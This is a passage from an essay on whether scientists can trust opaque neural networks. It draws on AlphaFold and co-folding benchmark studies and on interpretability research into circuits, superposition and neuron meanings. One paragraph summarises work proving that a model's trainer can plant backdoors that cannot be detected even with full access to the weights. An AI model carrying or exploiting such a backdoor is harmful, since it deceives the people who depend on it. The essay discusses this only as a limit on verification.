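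|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c × vol(K) × inj(K)⁻³

where vol and inj are two other geometric quantities. The proof doesn't mention the network, so the network's opacity has no bearing on whether the theorem is true.

Duede contrasts this with protein folding, where scientists treat a network's outputs as findings. In practice, biologists do both. Kovalevskiy and colleagues describe researchers who used a version of AlphaFold to study midnolin, a protein that helps cells destroy other proteins. The predicted structure suggested that two parts of midnolin close around a strand of the target protein. When the researchers altered or deleted that strand, midnolin no longer bound to the target. The experiment justified their conclusion, and they used AlphaFold only to decide what to test. But nobody will run such an experiment for most of the structures in the database, so anyone who treats one of them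 as a finding is relying on AlphaFold's track record.

### The record on protein structures

Much of that record comes from CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994. The organisers give teams the sequences of proteins whose experimental structures aren't yet public, and assessors later compare the teams' predictions with the experimental results. Because the contest is blind, developers can't adjust their methods to fit the answers, even unintentionally. A score above 90 out of 100 counts as close to experimental quality. Predictions rarely scored that high before 2020, when AlphaFold 2 did so for most of the proteins in the contest.

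CASP favours difficult proteins that are unlike those with known structures, whereas many human proteins have well-studied relatives. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues therefore also tested AlphaFold on a year of proteins from CAMEO, a continuous contest with a wider range of difficulty. AlphaFold did substantially better than copying the best available related structure, including when that structure came from a fairly close relative.

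A biologist also needs to know which parts of a prediction to believe, which is the purpose of the pLDDT score. The score is *calibrated* if residues that receive, say, 80 turn out to have an average accuracy of 80. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues checked this on 10,215 protein chains that weren't in the training data, with about 2.8 million residues. They measured actual accuracy by how well the distances between nearby atoms matched the experimental structure. The best-fitting line was

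actual accuracy = 0.967 × pLDDT + 1.9

so residues with a pLDDT of 90 had an average accuracy of about 89. That is very good calibration. But the correlation was 0.73, which means that pLDDT accounted for only about half of the variation in accuracy between residues. A user can predict the accuracy of a large group of residues well and that of a single residue much less well.

In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) tested predictions against density maps, which show where the electrons in a crystal are. A published crystal structure is somebody's interpretation of such a map, so when a prediction disagrees with it, the interpretation might be wrong. Terwilliger and colleagues calculated 102 maps using AlphaFold's predictions and without reference to the published structures, so any bias should have favoured AlphaFold. The published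 structures still fitted the maps much better, with an average correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.56 for the predictions.

They also measured how far each residue was from its position in the published structure:

| pLDDT | Median error | Residues off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Another crystal form of the same protein | 0.3 Å | 5% |

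The last row shows how much a protein's structure varies when it crystallises in a different arrangement, so AlphaFold's errors don't account for all of the 10% in the first row. Some of the rest comes from slight bends along the whole protein, which add up over long distances even when each part is right. Other errors were local. Among residues with a pLDDT above 70, 7% of side chains clearly conflicted with the map, compared with 2% for pairs of crystal structures. These errors were just as common among the residues that experimenters had singled out in their papers, which usually matter to the protein's function.

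A reliabilist should be fairly comfortable with these results. Terwilliger and colleagues note that the errors are about as frequent as AlphaFold's developers had estimated, so the track record already included a roughly correct error rate. Researchers can trust a prediction with high scores for a protein's overall shape, but they should check the details before using it to fit a drug into the protein.

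The calibration is less reassuring for proteins unlike those in the archive. Sarti and Cazals (2026), in *Fold or flop*, examined predictions for whole organisms and found many implausible shapes, such as single helices of 100 to 300 residues with sharp bends. These shapes often have a pLDDT above 70. A test on experimental structures would mostly miss this fault, because it can include only sequences whose structure experimenters have found.

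### Destroying a binding site

Drug developers want to know how a small molecule, or *ligand*, sits in a protein. Co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3 predict the protein's structure and the ligand's position, or *pose*, together. A pose usually counts as correct if its atoms are, on average, within 2 ångströms of their true positions.

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested whether AlphaFold 3 would notice that a ligand no longer had anywhere to bind. They took 285 known complexes and changed the residues that touch the ligand in three ways:

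- They replaced them all with glycine, the smallest residue, which removes the side chains that hold the ligand.
- They replaced them all with phenylalanine, which is bulky and avoids water, so that it fills the pocket.
- They replaced each one with a residue of very different size and polarity.

Among predictions with a confidence score above 80, AlphaFold 3 placed the ligand correctly in 78% of the unaltered complexes. After the changes, it still put the ligand in the original pose in 42% to 52% of them, depending on the change.

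Some of those predictions may be right. Masters and colleagues ran physical simulations of one of the proteins, CDK2, with its ligand ATP. ATP was bound 61% of the time in the normal protein and 42% of the time after the change to glycine, because ATP could still bind to the protein's backbone. After either of the other changes, it was never bound. A model that followed the physics should therefore have produced very different results for the glycine version than for the other two, but AlphaFold 3's results for the three changes were within ten percentage points of one another.

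Changes to the ligand gave more mixed results. ATP carries a negative charge that attracts it to a positively charged pocket. Masters and colleagues replaced the negative part with one to three positively charged groups, and the molecule no longer bound in the simulations. AlphaFold 3's prediction mostly stayed the same with one group, but with three it placed part of the molecule outside the pocket. It also gradually moved a sugar away from its site as the researchers blocked the sugar's hydrogen bonds. So AlphaFold 3 responds to chemistry to some extent, but often too weakly.

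Masters and colleagues suggest that the failures occur because changing a few residues hardly affects the search for related proteins. The model therefore probably receives the same alignment as before, in which the related proteins all have an intact binding site. This explanation fits with the finding that AlphaFold 3 tends to predict the same overall fold for a protein after damaging mutations.

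### New ligands for one protein

A year later, a much larger test on real ligands made the same model look better. Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) had determined hundreds of crystal structures while looking for drugs that block Mac1, part of a coronavirus protein. Of the 551 structures they had not published, 489 showed the ligand clearly enough to use as a test. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* uses these 489 to compare three co-folding models with docking, which tries a ligand in many positions in a fixed protein structure and scores each position with approximate physics.

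AlphaFold 3 and another co-folding model, Chai-1, each placed about 70% of the ligands correctly. Boltz-2 placed 53% and docking 40%. AlphaFold 3 did no worse on ligands chemically unlike any in its training data, and its confidence scores helped identify the correct poses.

AlphaFold 3 did badly at predicting changes in the protein's shape. In 20 of the structures, a loop of Mac1 swings out by about 8 ångströms to make room for the ligand, and the model predicted none of these open states. Another 19 structures had a twist in the backbone. The model predicted the twist in four of them, and also in eight structures that didn't have it. It often placed the ligand correctly even when it got the surrounding protein wrong. A ligand's position depends on the shape of the protein around it, so this would be odd behaviour for a model that worked from physical forces.

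Kim and colleagues also asked whether confidence scores could tell molecules that bind from molecules that don't. They used molecules that laboratories had already tested against three other proteins. The table gives the chance that a score ranks a random correct case above a random incorrect one, so 50% is guessing:

| Task | AlphaFold 3 confidence | Docking score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct or incorrect pose, Mac1 | 75.6% | 67.1% |
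| Binds or doesn't, σ₂ receptor | 56.1% | 78.8% |
| Binds or doesn't, AmpC | 60.5% | 76.5% |
| Binds or doesn't, dopamine D4 receptor | 46.4% | about 71% |

Docking had an advantage in the last three rows because researchers had used it to choose the molecules. Even so, a chemist who had come to trust AlphaFold 3's confidence score on Mac1 would have been badly misled by it on the dopamine receptor. The score was informative about where a molecule sits if it binds, but nearly useless for deciding whether it binds.

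These results also bear on robustness analysis, another of Durán and Formanek's grounds for belief. If several models that work in different ways agree on a result, the result is less likely to be an accident of one of them. Agreement between a co-folding model and docking is better evidence than agreement between two co-folding models with similar designs and training data. On Mac1, the sizes of AlphaFold 3's and Chai-1's errors were strongly correlated (0.72), and when AlphaFold 3 was badly wrong, the other co-folding models often made a similar mistake. The correlation between AlphaFold 3 and docking was only 0.45.

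### Familiar and unfamiliar complexes

Mac1 was a favourable case in one respect. Up to 326 earlier structures of it with other ligands were public before the models' training data ended, and all the new ligands bind in the same pocket. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, tested four models on 2,600 complexes involving many proteins, all released after the training data ended. For each complex, they found the most similar one in the training data, using

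similarity = share of the pocket in common × overlap of the two ligands' poses

All four models, including AlphaFold 3, became less accurate as similarity to the training complexes fell. Docking that started from the protein's true structure did about equally well at every level of similarity, so the unfamiliar complexes weren't inherently harder. When similarity was high, copying the ligand's pose from the most similar training complex did nearly as well as AlphaFold 3. This method can't be used in practice, because choosing the right complex to copy requires knowing the answer, but it shows how accurate predictions could be without any physics.

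Boltz-2 had learned from over 25,000 more archive entries than its predecessor. The extra entries made more of the test complexes familiar, but they didn't noticeably improve the results on unfamiliar ones.

Kim and colleagues found no effect of similarity, but they compared only the ligands' chemical structures, and every ligand in their test shared a pocket with many training examples. Two molecules with different chemical structures can occupy the same space in a pocket. Škrinjar and colleagues would rate such a pair as highly similar, while Kim and colleagues would give it a low similarity. The most likely explanation for the different results is that AlphaFold 3 does well with new molecules in a familiar pocket and much less well with new ways of binding.

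### How a wrong rule gets a good record

Suppose one model places a ligand by estimating the forces on it, and another places it wherever similar proteins hold similar molecules. For most complexes that experimenters study, the two rules give the same answer, because related proteins usually hold related molecules in the same way. Both models would have excellent records. They would disagree about a pocket full of phenylalanine, which no ordinary test includes. AlphaFold 3's rule is probably between these two, and closer to the second than one would guess from its success rate.

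The second model would still be useful to a chemist who is improving a known drug and makes hundreds of variants that fit the same pocket. For that purpose, it doesn't matter much why the predictions are right. But it would be dangerous to rely on the same model to predict whether a mutation in the pocket will stop the drug from working.

The classic example of this danger is a model for pneumonia patients. According to the magazine Nautilus, a team at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center wanted to predict which patients were at low risk of complications, so that the hospital could treat them as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate of several methods the team tried. Another method produced rules that people could read, and one of them was to send home patients who also had asthma. Asthma makes pneumonia much more dangerous, but the hospital had always sent such patients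 straight to intensive care, where they rarely developed complications. The researcher Rich Caruana and his colleagues, who reported the case, concluded that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern.

Further testing on the hospital's records would have confirmed that the networks were accurate, because the pattern in the records was real. The networks correctly predicted how patients fare under the usual treatment, but the hospital wanted to know how they would fare if it sent them home.

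A reliabilist can reply that the model was given the wrong test, since nobody had validated it for deciding whom to send home. This is correct. A trial in which doctors followed the model's advice would have exposed the problem, but only by putting patients with asthma at risk. A careful doctor might also have noticed, without looking at any model, that the records came from patients who had received different treatments, but the team found the problem by reading a rule.

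### Which cases are alike

The most serious objection to relying on a record is that every case belongs to many classes, each with its own record. Suppose a mutation changes the pocket where a drug binds to a viral protein, and a chemist uses AlphaFold 3 to predict whether the drug still fits. The mutated protein is more than 99% identical to one with a known structure, and AlphaFold 3 has an excellent record on such proteins. But its record on proteins with altered binding sites is poor. The records don't determine which class the chemist should use to judge the prediction.

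To choose correctly, the chemist needs to know which proteins the drug binds to in the same way, and which ones the learned rule gives the same answer for. A past success is a good guide to a new case only if the two cases are alike in both respects, or if the rule's answer changes whenever the binding does. Biochemists know something about what affects binding, but because the rule is opaque, they can't tell what affects its answers. In the binding-site tests, the model's answer often stayed the same when the real binding would have changed.

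The usual measures of similarity don't solve this problem. Škrinjar and colleagues found that a common threshold, which counts proteins as different if less than 40% of their sequences match, misses many pairs that share the same fold, pocket and way of binding. PoseBusters, a popular set of test complexes, was meant to measure performance on new cases, but 87% of its complexes score above 50 out of 100 for similarity to the training data. The high scores developers reported on it therefore largely reflected performance on familiar cases.

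Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, concludes that past success alone can't justify belief in a network's reliability. One reason is that training can produce many networks that do equally well on the same tests but behave differently in use. Another is that rare events are more common in many real settings than a bell curve would suggest, so even a large test set may miss most of the kinds of events that occur. Because the networks are opaque, scientists can't find out which of the equally good ones will be reliable in use.

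Duede also argues that people can't trust a network the way they trust an instrument. A mercury thermometer works through a physical process that follows known laws, and a simulation follows a procedure based on a theory. Knowing those laws or that theory gives scientists some idea of when the instrument will fail. Duede still thinks scientists can be justified in relying on networks, but that philosophers haven't yet explained how.

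Durán and Formanek could accept much of this, because they never claimed that past success was enough by itself. But the same difficulty applies to their other grounds for trusting a model. Someone who validates a model has to choose which measurements to compare it with, and an expert who vouches for it has to say which cases they are vouching for.

### What 3,000 successes establish

Suppose that a model passes 3,000 tests without a single failure. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The largest failure rate that would still allow such a run at least 5% of the time is given by

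(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

If a model passes about 3,000 random tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it fails on no more than about 0.1% of cases. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

The calculation is attractive because it needs no knowledge of how the model works, but it applies only to cases drawn from the same distribution as the tests. Suppose the model always fails on a certain kind of case, which makes up one in 10,000 of the cases in the tester's distribution. The chance that none appears in 3,000 tests is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74%. If users then ask about this kind of case 5% of the time, the model will fail at least 5% of the time, 50 times the limit. More tests of the same kind would help only if there were enough to include the rare cases and somebody recognised that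 the failures were all of one kind.

The tests also have to be independent. The complexes that Škrinjar and colleagues used include 171 structures of one coronavirus enzyme with different ligands. A model that has learned this enzyme's pocket will tend to get many of them right, so they provide much less evidence about other proteins than 171 unrelated complexes would. To account for this, Škrinjar and colleagues tested one complex from each group of similar ones, and the link between similarity and accuracy remained.

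### Choosing tests that could fail

Reliabilists have a good answer to part of the objection. Masters and colleagues discovered a serious weakness in AlphaFold 3 without examining its activations, and Škrinjar and colleagues found a measure of similarity that predicts the model's accuracy. Users can now keep separate records for familiar and unfamiliar complexes, and refuse to rely on the model when someone has altered the binding site. If testers keep dividing cases in this way, the record becomes a better guide to new cases, even if no one understands the model any better.

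But each team of testers chose how to divide the cases by guessing what rule the models had learned and looking for cases where that rule would fail. Masters and colleagues suspected that the models had learned patterns instead of physics, and Škrinjar and colleagues suspected that they had memorised poses. There are far too many ways to divide up proteins for anyone to try them all, so a tester with a better idea of the rule will usually find the important failures sooner.

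Even a very incomplete explanation can suggest what to test. Lu and colleagues found that giving two helices opposite charges inside ESMFold could make it predict a hairpin instead. This suggests testing ESMFold on real hairpins whose facing strands carry the same charge, which nobody would otherwise have much reason to do. If ESMFold depends too heavily on charge, its predictions for those proteins should be unusually bad, even if its average score is good.

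## Arguments that full understanding is out of reach

The fourth premise of the argument for understanding is that people can know a learned rule well enough to justify trusting it in untested cases. A rough account of a model can suggest where to test it, but the premise requires more than that. In a 2024 talk quoted in Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said he expected that, for fundamental reasons, people would never be able to interpret what happens inside neural networks, though they might find interesting clues.

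Full understanding of a trained network may be out of reach for several reasons. The network may have many equally good explanations, or one that is too hard to find. It may have no short explanation, or only one that uses concepts people don't have. Large networks also raise the practical problem of getting from an understanding of the parts to an understanding of the whole.

### Many explanations of one network

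The argument from non-uniqueness has three premises:

1. At a given level of description, at most one of several incompatible accounts of a network's steps can be right.
2. Researchers accept an account of a network if it passes certain tests.
3. Incompatible accounts of the same network can pass all of those tests.

If these premises are true, passing the tests doesn't show that anyone has understood the network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked the third premise by training networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

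They first looked for *circuits*, which are parts of a network that connect its inputs to its output. They ran each circuit by itself, and 85 got every answer right. They then tried to read each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. A reading passed if the gates' values matched the activations and followed from one another. An average of 536 readings passed per circuit, for a total of more than 45,000.

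The researchers also started with two formulas for XOR and looked for units in the network that behaved like the formulas' intermediate steps, even when those steps were changed. Both formulas passed this test perfectly, and the researchers found 159 ways to place them in the network.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings that explained a network rose from 38 to 910,000. The last few layers of a network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s contained 3,209 working circuits.

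These numbers make the problem look worse than it is, because some of the variety comes from insisting on logic gates. For example, this hand-built network also computes XOR, for inputs a and b that are each 0 or 1:

p = a + b
q = 2 − a − b
r = ReLU(p − q)
s = ReLU(q − p)
output = 1 − (r + s)/2

| a, b | p | q | r | s | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
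| 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

If any value above 0.5 counts as true, p means "at least one input is 1" and q means "at least one input is 0". If the threshold is 1.5, p means "both inputs are 1" and q means "both inputs are 0". Each reading consistently explains how the later steps follow from the earlier ones.

A patch shows that both readings are wrong. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1, 1 but replaces p with its value from 0, 1, which is 1. On the first reading, p is still true and q is still false, so the output should stay at 0. On the second, p and q are now both false, as they are for 0, 1, so the output should be 1. The network outputs 0.5. Reading p as the number of 1s and q as the number of 0s predicts this result, but one true-or-false value per unit can't express those counts.

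A better vocabulary and another experiment won't always narrow the possible explanations to one. Méloux and colleagues changed the intermediate steps in their second search, and neither formula was ruled out. They also report that choosing the simplest explanation didn't single one out. But XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation of it has few chances to fail. When they trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates, probably because a network that does more with the same parts has fewer to spare.

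The problem also occurs in large models. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that researchers can find different circuits for the same behaviour of a language model, depending on how they analyse it. Méloux and colleagues say that anyone who thinks the problem goes away at larger scales has to show why.

A pragmatist can reply that an explanation doesn't need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which are based on different underlying quantities but give the same predictions.

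Whether rival explanations undermine trust in a model depends on what they disagree about. If they predict different outputs for an untested input, running the model on that input will rule out at least one of them. If they agree about every input but place the steps of the computation in different parts of the model, the disagreement matters mainly to people who want to edit the model or monitor its activations. Researchers separated the matrix and coset accounts of the group networks by finding changes whose effects the two accounts predicted differently. The existence of several explanations is therefore a good reason to distrust claims of complete understanding, but people can still rely on what the surviving explanations have in common.

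### Searching for the smallest circuit

Méloux and colleagues tried every subset of units in their tiny networks. Nobody could do that for the addition network, whose 512 MLP units have 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, subsets. The argument from hardness is that there may be no practical shortcut.

Suppose each unit in a hidden layer responds to a group of inputs, and the output is positive if at least one unit responds. The smallest circuit that still gives a positive output for every input is the smallest collection of groups that covers all the inputs. Finding that collection is called the set cover problem. It is *NP-hard*, which means that a fast method guaranteed to solve it would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

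Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025) that many versions of the search for circuits in MLPs are intractable, and that even finding an approximate answer is often intractable.

These worst-case results show that every fast method fails on some networks, but not that training produces those networks. Training is also hard in the worst case. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that finding weights to fit a set of examples is NP-complete even for a network with three units, but gradient descent has since trained networks with billions of weights. This is only partly reassuring, because during training the loss shows how well the search is going. A researcher who finds a circuit with 40 parts can check that it works, but has no easy way to find out whether one with 20 parts exists.

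Understanding requires a circuit that is faithful, complete and short enough to grasp, but the circuit doesn't have to be the smallest one. A less ambitious search can take very little computation. For a single input, a researcher could remove the 512 units one after another and run the network after each removal until the answer changes, which it usually will. The circuit just before that change still gives the right answer and contains at least one unit it needs to do so. This takes at most 512 runs. Adolfi and colleagues also proved that some modest versions of the problem are tractable.

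Researchers already use such shortcuts on language models. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes ACDC, a method that tests which connections it can remove without much effect on a chosen behaviour. It also cites a study by Arora and colleagues, who recovered circuits that make verbs agree with their subjects. But a shortcut finds only one circuit when there may be many, and removing the parts in a different order may lead to another. Non-uniqueness is a bigger problem because the search is so hard, since researchers can't list the alternatives to the circuit they found.

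The worst case matters most if somebody has made a network hard to understand on purpose. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that the person who trains certain simple models can hide a backdoor that nobody could find efficiently, even with full access to the weights. Someone who receives a model from an untrusted supplier therefore can't assume that its learned rule is easy to find just because ordinary training tends to produce simpler rules.

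### Rules with no short form

A table of random numbers is the clearest example of an incompressible rule, one with no description much shorter than itself. Fewer than one in 500 possible tables has a description even ten bits shorter, because there are far fewer short descriptions than long ones. If a domain has no short rule, a faithful and complete explanation of a network that has fully learned it might be as long as the network.

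A network that has learned a random table can't predict entries it hasn't seen, though, so one that generalises must have found some regularity. The sceptic's best reply is that a regularity can also need a long description. Researchers spent decades trying to write rules for recognising objects and translating languages, and trained networks eventually did much better. This may be because the true rules consist of millions of small regularities that nobody can summarise, although the researchers may just not have been clever enough.

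A network's size isn't evidence that full understanding is out of reach. At 32 bits each, the addition network's 225,000 weights take up about 7.2 million bits, roughly 80 times the length of the complete table of answers, yet its rule has only four steps. Méloux and colleagues cite studies in which researchers removed many of a network's connections and found only a fraction were critical to its performance.

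Failure to find a short rule isn't strong evidence that none exists, either. The multiplication networks seemed to use every frequency at once until Nguyen put the numbers in a different order. A sceptic couldn't hope to settle the matter with a proof. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that, for strings above a certain length, a fixed system of proof can't establish that any particular one has no shorter description.

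Some of the information stored in language models is certainly incompressible. Suppose a model stores the birthdays of a million people born over the past century. Each date takes about 15 bits, so a description that gives every date can't be much shorter than 15 million bits. But an account of how the model looks up a date could still be short. Similarly, a person can understand how to use a telephone directory, and what would happen if a page were missing, without memorising it.

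Some evidence suggests that people can understand how models recall facts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) switched off units in language models to see which ones a fact depended on. They usually had to switch off many before the model got the fact wrong, but those units generally represented concepts related to the fact.

Separating the method from the stored content works less well if the stored items affect one another. Suppose a structure predictor has learned thousands of local patterns, and whether each applies depends on the patterns around it. A biologist could then know how the network retrieves a pattern and still not know how the protein folds. Nobody knows whether structure predictors work this way. If they do, people might still understand them for a limited range of proteins in which only a few patterns matter.

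### Concepts that people may not have

Gradient descent favours whatever internal categories lower the loss, whether or not people use them. A faithful explanation of a network might therefore depend on categories that no person can grasp. If so, the conjecture that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism would be false.

Researchers can easily find items they can't name inside networks, such as the small-molecule items in Boltz-2. But a concept without a name may still be easy to learn once somebody points it out.

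The best test of this so far used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became much stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero, in the form of directions in its activations that separated the lines of play it rated best from worse ones. They kept the concepts that seemed to go beyond human games and that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from example positions. Then they gave four top grandmasters puzzles based on these concepts, showed them AlphaZero's moves for similar puzzles and tested them on new ones. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set.

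This is strong evidence that people can learn some of what a superhuman system has learned. The grandmasters learned from examples alone, without verbal explanations of the concepts. It is weaker evidence that people could learn all of AlphaZero's concepts, because the researchers had already discarded those they couldn't teach to another network. With only four players, it is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from practice.

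The grandmasters may also have learned to find AlphaZero's moves without being able to explain them. That would still be useful, since predicting what a model would do in a new case is part of understanding it. But chess players have spent years studying the same board and pieces as AlphaZero. Biologists have no comparable experience with the atomic details that a co-folding model processes, so its concepts may be harder to teach them.

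### More features than neurons

The arguments so far apply to a network of any size. Researchers came to believe that the way large language models store information is a further obstacle.

A *neuron* is a single unit of a network, usually in an MLP. The simplest way to study a network would be to find out what each neuron responds to, but many neurons seem to be *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The most famous example is a neuron in the image recognition network InceptionV1 that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

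*Superposition* is one possible explanation. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a model has features in superposition if it represents more of them, at least approximately, as directions than its activations have dimensions. Two numbers, for instance, can hold three features:

A = (1, 0)
B = (−0.5, 0.87)
C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To check whether A is present, a later unit can multiply the two numbers by A's entries and add the results. The sum is 1 if only A is present and −0.5 if only B or only C is, and ReLU turns −0.5 into 0. So the unit detects A correctly as long as the features appear one at a time. If A and B appear together, each registers at half its actual strength. Superposition therefore suits features that rarely occur together. With thousands of dimensions, a network can fit a huge number of directions that barely interfere with one another.

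The first of the two numbers changes whenever any of the three features appears, so a researcher who studied only that number would see a meaningless mixture. Sparse autoencoders were meant to recover the separate directions. They found many items that seemed to make sense, but they left a lot out. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained one with 16 million items on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

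The items were also less clear than they had first looked. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams got different results from the same model, and that an item labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text or to text with no obvious connection. For practical purposes such as lie detection, the items generally worked no better than simpler methods.

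Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, as saying that much of what is inside networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

### Rereading the cat-and-car neuron

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its own evidence, and that superposition was the wrong explanation for neurons like the cat-and-car neuron. Cammarata, who had helped write the 2020 paper that made that neuron famous, calls the new essay a working hypothesis.

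Cammarata looked again at the images that excited the neuron and saw that they all contained a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds that V-shaped flames and foxes' faces also excite it, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. These extra cases matter because almost any group of pictures has something in common, so a label chosen after seeing the pictures proves little unless it also fits new ones. Cammarata made clear in a revision on 30 October, described in Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, that the neuron does still detect cats and cars.

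Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% of those in the retrained versions were. Across a 300-fold range of network sizes, Cammarata found that neurons in smaller networks covered broader categories. One neuron might respond to many kinds of car, where a larger network had a neuron for each kind. If superposition resulted from a shortage of neurons, the smaller networks should instead have mixed more unrelated things together.

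For language models, the main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Cammarata counts neuron *poles*, because a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each side can have its own meaning. The audit's estimates are:

| Share of neuron poles | Finding |
|---|---|
| About 90% | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
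| About 7% | Two related jobs |
| About 2% to 4% | Not yet understood |

Cammarata says the figures depend on how far one looks into a neuron's weak activations and on what one counts as a single thing. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

Comparisons with earlier work depend heavily on the standard used. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI had GPT-4 write short explanations of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. The explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in the same model. But a neuron can have one main meaning without an explanation that predicts most of its activity, so the newer standard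 is looser. The blogger thezvi makes a similar point about the more widely quoted jump from 1.7% to 90%, which also involves a different model.

Neel Nanda, who led the work on the addition network and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he thinks Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose and that several of the essay's example neurons still seem to have more than one meaning.

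The objection is stronger for some neurons than for others. Someone who knows that a neuron detects V shapes can make good guesses about how it will respond to new pictures. Another of Cammarata's examples is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this *recursive generalization* and compares it to a branch putting out smaller branches. The history explains the neuron's responses, but someone who knew only that it detects "iy" wouldn't expect it to respond to "do it yourself". A description has to list the offshoots to be useful for prediction, which makes it less clear that the neuron has a single function.

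Some of the warmest praise for the essay came from OpenAI staff. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had been in talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, so this praise isn't independent evidence, and the later experiments are more useful.

### Testing the neurons

Goodfire published a technical companion to the essay on 10 November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of its MLP activations on each run, its loss rose by only 2.9%. So the model's output on any one piece of text depends mostly on relatively few neurons. This makes a single answer easier to explain, but it doesn't shorten an explanation of the whole model, because the model uses different neurons for different texts.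 Average loss on ordinary text is also a poor measure of rare behaviour, which might rely on weak activations.

They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them. Another model used the descriptions in three tests:

- It predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, when the alternative was random text.
- It simulated a neuron's strong activations, token by token. Putting these in place of the real ones made up for 73% of the damage that removing the neuron did, as a share of what any such replacement could restore.
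- It wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

These tests answer part of Nanda's objection, because a description that was too loose would simulate the neuron poorly. The first test is the easiest to pass, since even a description as vague as "American places" would usually distinguish a passage about Colorado from random text. The simulation test is more demanding, and the simulation still left about a quarter of the recoverable damage unrepaired. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, but they found that most have one role that matters far more than any other.

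Shone and Dunlap, working in a research programme at Anthropic, reached compatible results by studying what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but it adds the name "John" in both cases. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

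The case that language models' neurons are mostly meaningless mixtures is now weak, but superposition could still occur elsewhere in the network. Neurons add their outputs to a vector that passes from layer to layer. In GPT-2 XL this vector has 1,600 entries, or one for every 192 neurons, so the neurons' outputs can't all point in perpendicular directions. Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, later layers would have to read information from a vector in which many meanings overlap.

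### From neurons to whole computations

Olah's *The Next Five Hurdles* treats superposition as only one of the field's problems. Another is how to get from understanding a model's pieces to understanding the whole model. Readable neurons make this problem more urgent, because even when only a small share of the parts are not understood, a large share of the model's computations can depend on them.

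Suppose that researchers understand 90% of a model's neurons and that one step in its reasoning uses ten. If the gaps are independent of one another, the chance that they understand all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The same calculation for other cases gives:

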